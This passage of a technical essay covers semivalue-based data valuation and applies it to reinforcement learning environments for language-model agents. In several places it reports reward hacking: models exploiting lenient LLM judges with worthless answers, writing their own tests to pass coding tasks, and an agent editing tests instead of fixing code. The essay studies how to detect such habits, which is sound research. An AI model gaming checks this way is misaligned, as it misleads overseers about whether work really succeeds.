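With simple Monte Carlo, the Banzhaf value would have looked as unstable as the Shapley value did. With SVARM, the Shapley value would probably have reached moderate agreement, though still well below Banzhaf's. Most of the published gap therefore comes from the estimators.

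Wang and Jia acknowledge in an appendix that the results also depend on the estimators, and say they chose the best-known one for each method. The experiments are therefore a fair comparison of the tools available in 2022, but a poor measure of how much the choice of semivalue alone matters.

The estimator can't explain leave-one-out's instability, because the method needs only 2,001 coalitions and involves no sampling. The budget allowed about 25 runs on each coalition, which still leaves noise of 0.2σ in each score. Removing one of the 2,000 photographs changes accuracy by much less than that.

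In a second experiment, Wang and Jia varied the amount of noise by averaging between one and 50 runs on each coalition. They valued 200 points from the CPU data set and 500 from CIFAR-10, and compared each ranking with a reference ranking that used 50 runs per coalition. The Banzhaf value stayed closest to its reference, and its advantage grew as the noise increased. They got similar results when the noise came from random disturbances of the model's parameters during training. But each valuation, including the reference, used only 2,000 coalitions. For the 500 CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 coalitions cover only four random orders, so even the Shapley reference was a rough estimate.

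Only tests on very small data sets avoid these problems. Wang and Jia's exact test on ten artificial points also favoured Banzhaf, but they had made the noise equal by design. Li and Yu used real training noise in their tests on iris and phoneme, and the best weights were close to Banzhaf's. These tests are probably the cleanest support for the theorem, but they cover only ten points from each data set.

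### Twenty data sets

Li and Yu also ran a much larger comparison. They valued 1,000 points from each of 18 data sets, and 2,000 each from MNIST and FMNIST (small pictures of clothing). They limited each sampled valuation to 400,000 training runs and repeated it with ten seeds. They describe the ten rankings as independent, which suggests that each used its own sample of coalitions. The models were mostly logistic regressions trained on each point once, so the seed set the starting weights and the order of the data.

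They tried 21 values of $w$, the inclusion probability in the weighted Banzhaf value, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. These are the average Spearman correlations for five of the data sets:

| Data set | Most stable $w$ | Agreement at that $w$ | Banzhaf ($w$ = 0.5) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |
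| bioresponse | 0.00 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.122 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |

Banzhaf rankings were more consistent than Shapley rankings on all 20 data sets, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.15. Permutation sampling completes 400 orders of 1,000 points with this budget. The estimators again differed in precision, with about 22 times as much seed noise in each value for permutation sampling as for MSR.

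Comparing different values of $w$ is more informative, because Li and Yu used MSR for all of them except 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value ($w = 1/2$) was the most stable on only one data set, letter. The best $w$ was below one half on 16 data sets and above it on three. Choosing the best $w$ for each data set in hindsight raised the average correlation from 0.81 to 0.90. The Banzhaf value was still usually a decent choice, with its largest shortfalls on gas (0.729 against 0.959) and har (0.741 against 0.956).

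The low values of $w$ support the idea that differences between points fade as coalitions grow. At $w = 0.05$, a coalition has about 50 of the 1,000 points, and only one run in 20 includes a given point. If σ were the same for all coalitions, the seed noise in each value would be 2.3 times as large as with Banzhaf. Yet the rankings for gas, har, pendigits and texture were most consistent at 0.05. On these data sets, the differences between points must have been large enough in small coalitions, or the noise low enough, to offset this increase.

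At $w = 0$, a point's value is the score of a model trained on that point alone, minus the score of an untrained model. This needs only 1,001 runs, and on bioresponse it gave almost identical rankings every time. One likely reason is that a single point has no order to shuffle, so only the starting weights vary. But few people need to know how useful a point would be as the only training example.

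### Stable rankings and wrong labels

To test whether the values were useful, Li and Yu gave a fifth of the points wrong labels and flagged the lowest-valued fifth of each ranking. Flagging points at random would give an F1 score of about 0.20.

| Data set | Best $w$ for finding wrong labels | F1 at that $w$ | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.229 |
| 2dplanes | 0.05 | 0.609 | 0.346 | 0.412 |
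| letter | 0.05 | 0.552 | 0.467 | 0.336 |
| bioresponse | 0.05 | 0.502 | 0.481 | 0.293 |
| phoneme | 0.05 | 0.492 | 0.382 | 0.376 |

The best $w$ for this task was 0.05 on 13 of the 20 data sets, but it was not the most stable $w$ on any of them. On 2dplanes, the best $w$ was 0.05 and the most stable was 0.80. The Banzhaf value was far more consistent than Shapley on this data set but found fewer of the wrong labels. Beta Shapley with parameters (16, 1), which favours small coalitions, had a correlation of only 0.424 there but an F1 score of 0.572.

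This makes sense if a wrong label does the most harm when there is little other data to counteract it. Marginal contributions to large coalitions may then rank points consistently by something other than label correctness, such as how typical each point is of its class.

Stability still helps up to a point, because a ranking that is mostly noise can't be used to find wrong labels. On MNIST, the Shapley value had a correlation of 0.011 and an F1 score barely better than chance. Banzhaf detected wrong labels better than Shapley on 18 of the 20 data sets, equally well on covertype and worse on 2dplanes.

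Wang and Jia's own test was less favourable to Banzhaf. They gave wrong labels to a tenth of the points in 13 data sets, trained small neural networks, and flagged the lowest-valued tenth as mislabelled. Banzhaf had the highest F1 score on six data sets. Shapley scored highest on Fraud (0.65 against 0.47 for Banzhaf), Wind (0.57 against 0.36) and 2DPlanes (0.512 against 0.422). Averaged over the 13 data sets, the published scores are 0.33 for Banzhaf and 0.35 for Shapley, although Wang and Jia describe Banzhaf as the best overall.

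The size of the data set seems to matter. Banzhaf beat Shapley on all four of the larger sets, MNIST, FMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Click. On the nine sets with 200 points, each method won four times and they tied once. We would expect this if much of Banzhaf's advantage comes from MSR, because the noise in permutation sampling grows with the number of players while the noise in MSR does not. The larger sets also differ in other ways, including the type of data, so the pattern is only suggestive.

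Banzhaf values did better in another test, which involved retraining a network and picking higher-valued points more often. They gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 data sets. The gains were small, averaging 1.6 percentage points over treating all points equally and 0.8 over Shapley values.

### A benchmark with fewer models

In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared 11 valuation methods on the same tasks. They valued 1,000 points at a time and repeated the experiments 50 times. The Banzhaf value was no better than random numbers at finding wrong labels or corrupted inputs, while Shapley and Beta Shapley were better than random numbers at both. When they removed or added points in order of value, the Banzhaf value did better than random numbers, but the two Shapley methods did much better still.

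The limited budget probably explains much of what looks like a serious failure. Jiang and colleagues limited Banzhaf to 1,000 trained models for 1,000 points. MSR has to average out the contributions of all the other points, and with as many models as points, the sampling error in each value is at least about as large as a typical value, even if training has no randomness. Li and Yu used 400 times as many runs for the same number of points.

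The 1,000-model limit did not apply to Shapley and Beta Shapley, for which Jiang and colleagues used settings similar to those in the original papers. A single random order of 1,000 points can require training 1,000 models. The benchmark also used logistic regression, so it gives little information about seed noise, the problem the Banzhaf value is supposed to solve. It does show that Banzhaf values from MSR are of little use when only about one model is trained per player.

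Data-OOB, which is not a semivalue, was the best method at finding wrong labels. It trains many weak models on random samples of the data and checks how often each point's label matches the predictions of models that did not train on that point. On the MiniBooNE data set with a fifth of the labels wrong, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random values. Jiang and colleagues found no method that was best at every task.

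### Changing the metric

Each of these experiments uses a single metric to score the model, usually accuracy. Choosing another reasonable metric may change how the data points rank by value, even without noise in training.

Mélissa Tamine and three co-authors measured this in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, using eight data sets of 100 training points. They used the same random orders and training seed for every metric, so neither sampling nor seeds could cause a difference. They report Kendall correlations, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

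The table compares rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on two other metrics, the F1 score of the classifier itself and log-loss. Log-loss depends on the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the correct answers.

| Data set | Accuracy and F1: Shapley | Accuracy and F1: Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss: Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
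| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

On Titanic, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed the order of about 60 percent of the pairs under Shapley and 3 percent under Banzhaf. Banzhaf was more robust than Shapley on seven of the eight data sets, all but Pol.

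On Titanic, accuracy and F1 agree most about which points help when coalitions are medium-sized, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight, and less when they are very small or very large. On Breast, the two metrics agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue hardly matters. The Banzhaf value's advantage therefore depends on the coalition sizes at which the two metrics agree, not on the safety margin.

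Banzhaf's advantage mostly disappears when the score is log-loss. Banzhaf had the higher correlation on three data sets and Shapley on five, and Banzhaf's best result was only 0.38. To save time, the experimenters stopped adding points to an order once ten additions had left the score practically unchanged, which may have contributed to the difference between the accuracy and log-loss results. Accuracy on 50 test examples moves in steps of two percentage points, so many additions do not change it, and the rule could have ended some orders before they reached the medium sizes. Log-loss changes slightly with almost every added point, so the rule would rarely have applied to it.

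The same paper includes a small test of seed noise that estimates all the semivalues from random orders, so differences between estimators don't affect the comparison. It compares rankings from a logistic regression with rankings from a neural network over five runs, each with a different seed and new estimates. On four data sets, the average Spearman correlation was between 0.62 and 0.82 for Shapley and between 0.67 and 0.93 for Banzhaf. The standard errors were 0.11 to 0.21 for Shapley and 0.03 to 0.07 for Banzhaf. Random orders spread the training runs evenly over all subset sizes, which suits Shapley better, so these results are some evidence that Banzhaf's stability does not come only from MSR.

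### Equally defensible scores

In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Hannah Diehl and Ashia Wilson argue that many utility functions, not only the well-known metrics, can be equally defensible for the same task and lead to the same final model, yet divide the credit very differently. Someone running a valuation in bad faith can try several and keep the one that favours a preferred supplier.

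They tested three such choices on three classification tasks and two regression tasks:

- *Small coalitions*: whether to train on very small coalitions at all, or to give every coalition below some size the score of an untrained model. They tried cut-offs up to a tenth of the data.
- *Scale*: whether to score a regression by its mean squared error or by the square root of that error. Both always agree on which of two models is better.
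- *Costs*: how much worse a false alarm is than a missed case.

On a credit data set, the choice of how to treat small coalitions could raise the median point's Shapley value by about five times the average value, and some points' values by up to 15 times. It also changed Shapley rankings a lot, but Banzhaf rankings very little. With 1,000 points, Shapley gives a tenth of its weight to coalitions with fewer than 100 other members, while Banzhaf gives them practically none.

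Weighted Banzhaf values with a low $w$ lack this protection. At $w = 0.05$, often the best setting for finding wrong labels, nearly all coalitions drawn from 1,000 points have fewer than 100 members. If the utility function gave all of these coalitions an untrained model's score, almost every value would be close to zero.

For changes in scale and costs, Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings moved about as much as Shapley rankings. The three picture sources show how a change of scale can alter a ranking. Suppose we replace accuracy with the average number of pictures per mistake, so that 72 percent accuracy, or 28 mistakes in 100 pictures, becomes 3.57. A more accurate model still scores higher, but the Banzhaf values become 0.92 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.83 for C, which moves C ahead of B. The new scale stretches differences between good models, so it gives more credit to C, which helps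 most when the other sources are already present.

A change of scale cannot alter leave-one-out rankings. They depend only on the order of the scores of the sets with one player missing, and a change of scale preserves that order. In the example, leave-one-out ranks the sources C, A, B on both scales.

Diehl and Wilson also looked at the common practice of dropping the lowest-valued tenth of the data. Depending on the data set and the choice they varied, between 2 and 5 percent of all points could be kept or dropped. That may be tolerable for cleaning a large data set, but it matters more to a supplier whose payment depends on the result.

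Disagreement between metrics does not average out with more training runs, as seed noise does. Checking for it takes little compute if the models trained on each coalition are still available, because they only need to be scored again with the new metric. Diehl and Wilson's score is the true positive rate minus a weight times the false positive rate. Because semivalues are linear, valuing each point once under each rate is enough to calculate its value for any weight. Someone who wants to manipulate the result can use the same calculation to choose a weight that suits them.

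## How much reinforcement learning runs vary

In reinforcement learning, each update uses rollouts that the current model has just generated, whereas an image classifier trains on data that exists before training starts. A chance difference early in a reinforcement learning run can therefore change what the model trains on for the rest of the run.

### Where the randomness comes from

Every coalition's training run starts from the same trained model, but runs can differ by chance even before the first update. Many developers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, whose starting values are partly random. In *DAGent* (2026), which trained research agents, the seed set both the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trained agents to develop machine learning software, varied the order of the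 tasks and the sampling of rollouts, which are the model's attempts at a task. Two attempts at the same task usually differ because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random.

Environments and verifiers also add randomness. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an agent that ran past its 30-minute limit got no reward, so a slow computer could turn a success into a failure.

Hardware can also change a run, so fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same training run twice. Processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals because of rounding. Occasionally this changes the model's next word, and with it the rest of the attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the same agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across repeated tests. The scores still varied at temperature 0, where a model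 always picks its most likely next word.

### How an early success grows

Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which can amplify a lucky attempt as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, say eight, and the verifier scores each one.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
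3. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
4. The model makes its next attempts with these new probabilities.

A rare success has a strong effect, but only in the runs where it happens. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.5, whereas if seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.35. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

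Suppose that a useful behaviour appears in one attempt per thousand and each training step has 256 attempts. Before training changes this rate, about 8 percent of runs would go ten steps without producing the behaviour, while 12 percent would produce it at least five times. Suppose also that the rate doubles every ten steps once training starts to reinforce the behaviour. A run where this growth starts 20 steps earlier than in another run then uses the behaviour four times as often, until growth levels off. Seed noise in this example depends on when training stops. It is largest while the behaviour is spreading, and it can almost disappear if every run eventually settles at the same rate.

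A model rarely learns a behaviour from one lucky attempt. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with other language models as judges. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{". The model collected between 234 and 804 rewards for one of these tricks before the trick took hold. Chance evens out somewhat over that many rewards, and Lyu and colleagues could predict which trick would take hold first by multiplying how often the starting model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 of the main runs where any took hold. Luck should matter more for behaviours that start out earning less than one reward per step.

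The tricks took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On hard problems, an accepted trick was often the only success in its group and received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy ones. The seeds in this experiment also changed how often the starting model used each trick, so the differences between seeds are not due to random training noise alone.

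In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured the effect of chance more directly. They trained a model on programming tasks with a loophole that let it pass by writing its own tests, and recorded the first step at which at least half of its attempts exploited the loophole. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times with different seeds. When they used the median step from five runs to predict the median from the other five, the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average, and by 45 percent for the least predictable recipe.

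### Seed noise and evaluation noise

A run's measured score also depends on luck in the final test. If the trained model succeeds in a fraction $p$ of independent test rollouts, and the test has $R$ of them, the variance of a single run's score is approximately

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{R}$$

The first term is seed noise and the second is evaluation noise. Their sum replaces $\sigma^2$ in the earlier estimator formulas.

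More test rollouts reduce only the second term. With illustrative values of $p = 10$ percent and $R = 500$, evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If seed noise is 5 points, the totals are:

| Training runs averaged | Test rollouts per run | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.18 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.09 points |
| 2 | 250 | 3.78 points |

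Doubling the number of test rollouts barely reduces the noise, but splitting the original 500 rollouts between two training runs removes more than a quarter of it.

The formula treats every rollout as independent, but tests usually repeat the same tasks. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) tested one model four times on AIME 2024, a maths contest with 30 questions. The model averaged 54 percent. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 9.1 points at that average, and the actual figure was 6.4. Four tests give only a rough estimate, but we should expect the actual figure to be lower than the formula's, because a model gets some questions right or wrong nearly every time.

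A test score also depends on which tasks are sampled. Suppose a test uses 500 rollouts, ten on each of 50 tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task. Repeating the test on the same tasks would give exactly the same score, but a fresh sample of 50 tasks would shift it by about 4.2 points. Testing every coalition on the same tasks removes much of this variation from the comparison, though the ranking is then specific to those tasks.

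In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested each of nine finished models 20 times on maths problems and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They did not retrain any model, so these figures don't include variation between training runs, although researchers sometimes quote evaluation noise as if it did. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent attempts at 30 questions should not give a standard deviation much above 9 points. They also found that moving the same model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 percent.

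The main source of noise can be training or evaluation, depending on the study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, by contrast, most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the evaluation. Sampling repeatedly from one trained model can't separate the two sources. *RLiD* (2026), which trained models on puzzles, notes this limitation in its own repeated tests.

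### Measured variation between runs

The problem is older than language models. As *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that randomness in deep reinforcement learning made reported improvements hard to interpret. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues showed that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable. Their work helped establish the recommended practice of using interval estimates and averages that resist outliers.

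Recent measurements of the variation between reinforcement learning runs of language models range from a fraction of a point to 35 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared training on a correct answer key with training on a key written by a language model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a typical figure from experiments on one or a few processors. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) trained an agent to correct four specific mistakes in using websites.

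| Source | Setting | Training runs | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench* | 35B agent, software tasks | 3 | 1.0 |
| *DAGent* | Qwen3-8B, research tasks | 3 | below 1.6 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B model, code | 3 | about 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B model, code | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 8B agent, software tasks | 3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
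| *Judging Is Not Enumerating* | Correct answer key | 6 | 0.3 |
| *Judging Is Not Enumerating* | Model-written answer key | 6 | 2.6 |
| Verma | Various experiments | not given | about 5 |
| Sahu and Pandey | 35B agent, single corrections | 5 | 4 to 35 |

B stands for billions of parameters. The rows are not fully comparable. The three runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* also differed slightly in their settings. Sahu and Pandey combined reinforcement learning with imitation for two of the corrections and used imitation alone for the other two.

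The small figures may understate the variation, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the noise is normal, an estimate of 1.0 point from three runs is consistent with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 points.

Part of the spread probably also comes from differences in what the tests measure. Most benchmarks average over many tasks and skills, so a run's bad luck with one skill has little effect on the total. Sahu and Pandey instead measured how often the agent took one action. Someone who values environments by their effect on a single behaviour should expect noise closer to what Sahu and Pandey found.

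Runs from the same batch may also agree better with each other than with runs from another time. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a simulated online shop and reported 65.6 percent success with the standard algorithm, from a single seed. Two additional runs of the same algorithm with other seeds scored 47.7 and 46.9 percent. These runs may have differed from the first in more than the seed, but nobody could have predicted the gap of about 18 points from the difference of less than a point between them.

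Reporting results from one seed still seems to be common. Sahu and Pandey write that researchers routinely report gains for agents from a single run or a handful, and Verma describes one or three seeds as usual, though neither gives a count. Sahu and Pandey measured noise of roughly 30 points on the two corrections that required a click in the right place. They calculate that with about that much noise, a comparison of single runs would make a 7.7-point improvement look like a decline between 33 and 44 percent of the time.

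### Noise that depends on the training set-up

Equal weights are best when the noise has the same size for every coalition. In the experiment with two answer keys, scores from the model-written key had about 60 times the variance of scores from the correct key, even with the same training script and settings. Verma reports that storing a model's weights in 4 bits cut the standard deviation between runs to about a third. If answer keys and number formats change the noise this much, different sets of environments probably produce different amounts of noise too.

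It is hard to predict whether a more successful configuration will vary more or less between runs. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied reinforcement learning from recorded data, without language models. With two algorithms, the more successful configurations were often more variable, while with a third they were less variable in some environments. Noise therefore need not rise or fall steadily as a coalition grows, although Li and Yu's Kronecker noise requires it to. None of these experiments compared different sets of environments, so a valuation would need its own measurement of the noise.

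Evaluation noise depends on a model's success rate, even if seed noise is the same for every model. With 500 rollouts, the standard error is 1.3 points for a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time and 2.2 points for one that succeeds half the time.

### Runs that split into two groups

The theory depends more on equal noise than on a normal distribution. The safety margin doesn't depend on the distribution, and the variance formulas need only independent errors with equal variance. But the earlier estimates of how often two players end up in the wrong order assume a normal distribution. Averages over many runs are usually close to normal, except when a rare event causes most of the variation. For example, if 2 percent of runs discover a behaviour, a group of 50 runs has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them.

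Sahu and Pandey found signs that runs split into two groups on one correction, which required the agent to click a "Remote" filter on a job site. About 40 percent of runs ended with a success rate near 9 percent, and the other 60 percent ended near 80 percent. When they retrained one set-up with identical settings, its success rate went from 5 to 86 percent. A statistical test for two groups gave a p-value of 0.07 with ten runs, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. With five runs the p-value was 0.38, so three or five seeds would usually miss a split like this one.

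Researchers have seen clearer splits outside reinforcement learning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that near the scale where a skill appears, scores formed separate clusters across seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either reliably solved a task or failed entirely, depending on their random starting weights. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

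Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of runs discover a behaviour and score $h$, while the rest score $l$. The mean is $\pi h + (1-\pi)l$, and the seed noise has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \pi(1-\pi)(h-l)^2$$

For the "Remote" filter, this gives a mean of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 35 points, although hardly any run scores near 52 percent. The noise changes with the chance of discovery. If successful and unsuccessful runs score 70 points apart, the standard deviation is 15 points when 5 percent of runs succeed, 35 points when half do, and 15 points again when 95 percent do. If each added environment makes discovery more likely, the middle-sized coalitions, which make up most of the Banzhaf average, could be the noisiest.

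### What a mean can hide

The mean is still the right number for someone who will train once and cares only about the expected score. For other purposes it can be misleading, because very different effects can produce the same mean. Suppose that 40 percent of runs score 80 out of 100 and the rest score 10, for a mean of 38. Adding one environment raises the share of successful runs to 60 percent. Adding another instead lifts the score of unsuccessful runs from 10 to 33. Either one raises the mean to about 52. A developer who needs the behaviour to appear should prefer the first environment, while one who mainly wants to avoid very poor runs may prefer the second.

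The difference is greater for harmful behaviour. A mean rate of 1 percent could come from every run misbehaving in 1 percent of its attempts, or from one run in 80 misbehaving in 80 percent of its attempts while the others never misbehave.

One alternative utility is the *log-odds* of success, $\log(p/(1-p))$. On this scale, going from 1 to 2 percent counts about 18 times as much as going from 50 to 51 percent. It suits rare behaviours whose frequency training multiplies rather than raises by a fixed amount. Deng and colleagues used a similar scale in a simulator of their training runs. The simulator predicted when a loophole would take over to within 11.3 percent, more accurately than five real runs did.

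Log-odds work badly when a behaviour is absent, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. A run with no successes then scores −6.9 after 500 test rollouts but −7.6 after 1,000, so the size of the test affects the result. Converting to log-odds also leaves the two groups of runs as separate as before.

Another option is the *probability of onset*, the chance that a run passes some threshold, estimated by the fraction of runs that pass. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half of all rollouts. Lyu and colleagues required a rise of at least five points in two successive tests. Reducing each run to pass or fail loses almost no information when scores form two well-separated groups, since all that matters is which group a run belongs to, but it discards a lot when scores are spread smoothly, and the choice of threshold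 can then decide the ranking.

The time to onset keeps more information, especially if the behaviour eventually appears in nearly all runs, but it needs a rule for runs where the behaviour never appears. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for those runs, which understates how late they are.

A developer can postpone this choice by saving each run's success rate at several points in training, since all of these utilities can be computed from those records. If the final rates form one cluster, the mean rate is a reasonable default. If they form two, the probability of onset is easier to interpret, and the developer can report the average rate among successful runs alongside it.

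### Reusing seeds

If two runs with the same seed tend to be lucky or unlucky together, using that seed for both removes some noise from their comparison. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. When both have the same variance, the difference between averages over $m$ matched pairs has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{m}$$

With independent seeds, the correlation $\rho$ between outcomes is zero. *FlowCred* (2026) proves the version for unequal variances and uses it to compare prompts for a video generator. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that reusing seeds helped in an economic simulation when outcomes were positively correlated. If the correlation were negative, reusing seeds would make the comparison noisier than using independent ones.

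In reinforcement learning, the correlation between runs that share a seed is probably low. The seed can give two runs the same initial adapter, but different coalitions contain different tasks, so the runs soon apply the same random numbers to different words. Each update then moves the two models further apart, and hardware differences add noise that no seed controls.

The best available evidence comes from Sahu and Pandey. For three of the corrections, they trained with eight seeds on each of three separate batches of rollouts. This design isolates the part of a seed's effect that stays the same when the training data changes, which is the part that reusing a seed could cancel. That part made up at most 10 percent of the variance, so cancelling it would lower the standard deviation by only about 5 percent. For the "Remote" filter, the hardest of the three, the choice of rollouts accounted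 for 48 percent of the variance. Much of the variance therefore came from what the agent happened to do before training, which reusing a seed would not reproduce for a different coalition.

Reusing seeds takes no extra compute, so even a small benefit may justify it. A sensible design gives each coalition and its complement the same seed and draws a new seed for the next pair. The regression on complementary pairs then cancels whatever the two runs share. Using a single seed for the whole valuation is riskier, because an environment may happen to work unusually well with that seed, and sampling more coalitions would not average this out.

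## Valuing reinforcement learning environments by training on random subsets

When scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing one run that includes an environment with one that leaves it out is almost useless. The difference between two runs on the same environments has a standard deviation of about 7 points, which would hide a 4-point effect. Training on many random subsets works better because every run then provides information about every environment.

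### The procedure

Suppose that a developer trains a coding agent on ten environments and notices that it sometimes edits the tests instead of fixing the program. To find out which environments teach this habit, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Write down how to detect the behaviour, and fix a set of test tasks that come from none of the ten environments. The utility is the percentage of test rollouts in which the agent edits a test, so a positive value means that an environment makes the habit more common.
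2. Decide how long a run on a subset lasts and how it divides its rollouts among the environments.
3. Train four or five times on one subset to get a rough estimate of σ, and use it to set the number of runs.
4. Draw random subsets in a balanced design, so that each environment is in half of them, and add the complement of every subset.
5. Train once on each subset, always from the same starting model. Repeat a run if a machine broke down, but keep it if the training itself collapsed, because one of the environments may have caused the collapse.
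6. Test every final model on the same tasks.
7. Fit a regression of the scores on which environments took part. The coefficients are the estimated values, and the residuals give an interval for each.
8. Test the environments with the largest values again, using fresh runs.

The last step matters because picking the largest estimates favours those that are too high by chance. With 48 runs and σ at 5 points, each estimate has a standard error of 1.44 points, and its 95 percent interval extends 2.9 points either way. If none of the ten environments had any effect, the largest estimate would still average 2.2 points. The estimate for an environment with a true effect of 1 point would be statistically significant about one time in ten, and would then average 3.5 points. Estimates from fresh runs don't have this bias if the developer analyses those runs separately from the first set.

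The fresh runs can also show what dropping the suspect environment from the real mixture would do, by comparing runs on all ten environments with runs on the other nine. With a one-sided test, detecting a 4-point effect with 80 percent power takes about 20 runs of each kind. Testing a second suspect takes only about 20 more runs, since both comparisons can use the same runs on the full set.

### What ten environments cost

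An experiment has 80 percent *power* for an effect if it would detect an effect of that size four times out of five. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the standard error must then be at most the effect divided by 2.8. For random halves, whose variance is $4\sigma^2/m$, the number of runs needed to detect an effect of size $\delta$ is

$$m = 4\sigma^2\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 5$ and $\delta = 4$, this gives 49 runs for all ten environments together. The variance formulas for the other estimators give the rest of the table.

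| Method | Runs for a 4-point effect | Runs for a 1-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves (Banzhaf) | 49 | 785 |
| Permutation sampling (Shapley) | 245 | 3,925 |
| Leave-one-out, best allocation | 212 | 3,400 |
| Leave-one-out, equal repeats | 275 | 4,320 |

If every set gets the same number of runs, leave-one-out needs 25 runs on each of 11 sets. The full set is used in all ten comparisons, so it is more efficient to train on it about 52 times and on each of the other sets 16 times. The number of runs listed for Shapley depends more on the estimator than on the semivalue. The sample-reusing estimator from *One Sample Fits All* would need only about 90 runs.

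These figures assume that each environment adds the same amount to any subset, and that a regression removes the contributions of the other environments. Without the regression, random halves would need about 120 runs if all ten environments had 4-point effects. Even with the regression, the developer needs about 60 runs instead of 49 if they draw every subset independently, because the subsets are never perfectly balanced. The balanced design in step 4 avoids nearly all of these extra runs.

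The table also does not correct for testing ten environments at once. If all ten are harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent. Testing each at the 0.5 percent level lowers this to about 5 percent but raises the number of runs needed from 49 to 83. A developer who plans to check flagged environments again anyway can skip the correction and accept some false alarms in the first round.

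Detecting small effects takes many runs because the number required grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect size, $\sigma/\delta$. Few developers could afford the 785 runs needed to detect a 1-point effect. Sahu and Pandey measured noise of 35 points for one behaviour, and at that level even a 4-point effect would take about 2,400 runs to detect.

### What happens to a missing environment's training steps

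The formula takes $U(S)$ as given, but for environments the developer has to define it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a language model for agents, describes a single reinforcement learning stage across all available environments, from software engineering and search to maths and safety. If the developer removed one environment, the stage could either be shorter or spend more steps on the others.

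To see how much this choice matters, suppose a run on all ten environments lasts 1,000 steps, 100 in each, and only environment X teaches the agent to edit tests. Every 100 steps in X raise the rate of test editing by 4 points.

| What happens to a missing environment's steps | Banzhaf value of X | Banzhaf value of each other environment | Effect of dropping X from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run is shorter | 4 | 0 | −4 |
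| The remaining environments share them | 8 | −0.9 | −4 |
| Neutral filler tasks take them | 4 | 0 | −4 |

If the run always lasts 1,000 steps, X gets 200 of them in a typical subset of five environments, so its value doubles. The other nine seem to suppress the habit only because they take steps away from X. The effects are also no longer additive, which undermines the calculation of how many runs are needed.

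With shorter runs, each environment's estimated value includes some of any effect of training in general, and a run may miss later parts of the training schedule. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for example, the maximum response length rises from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens partway through training.

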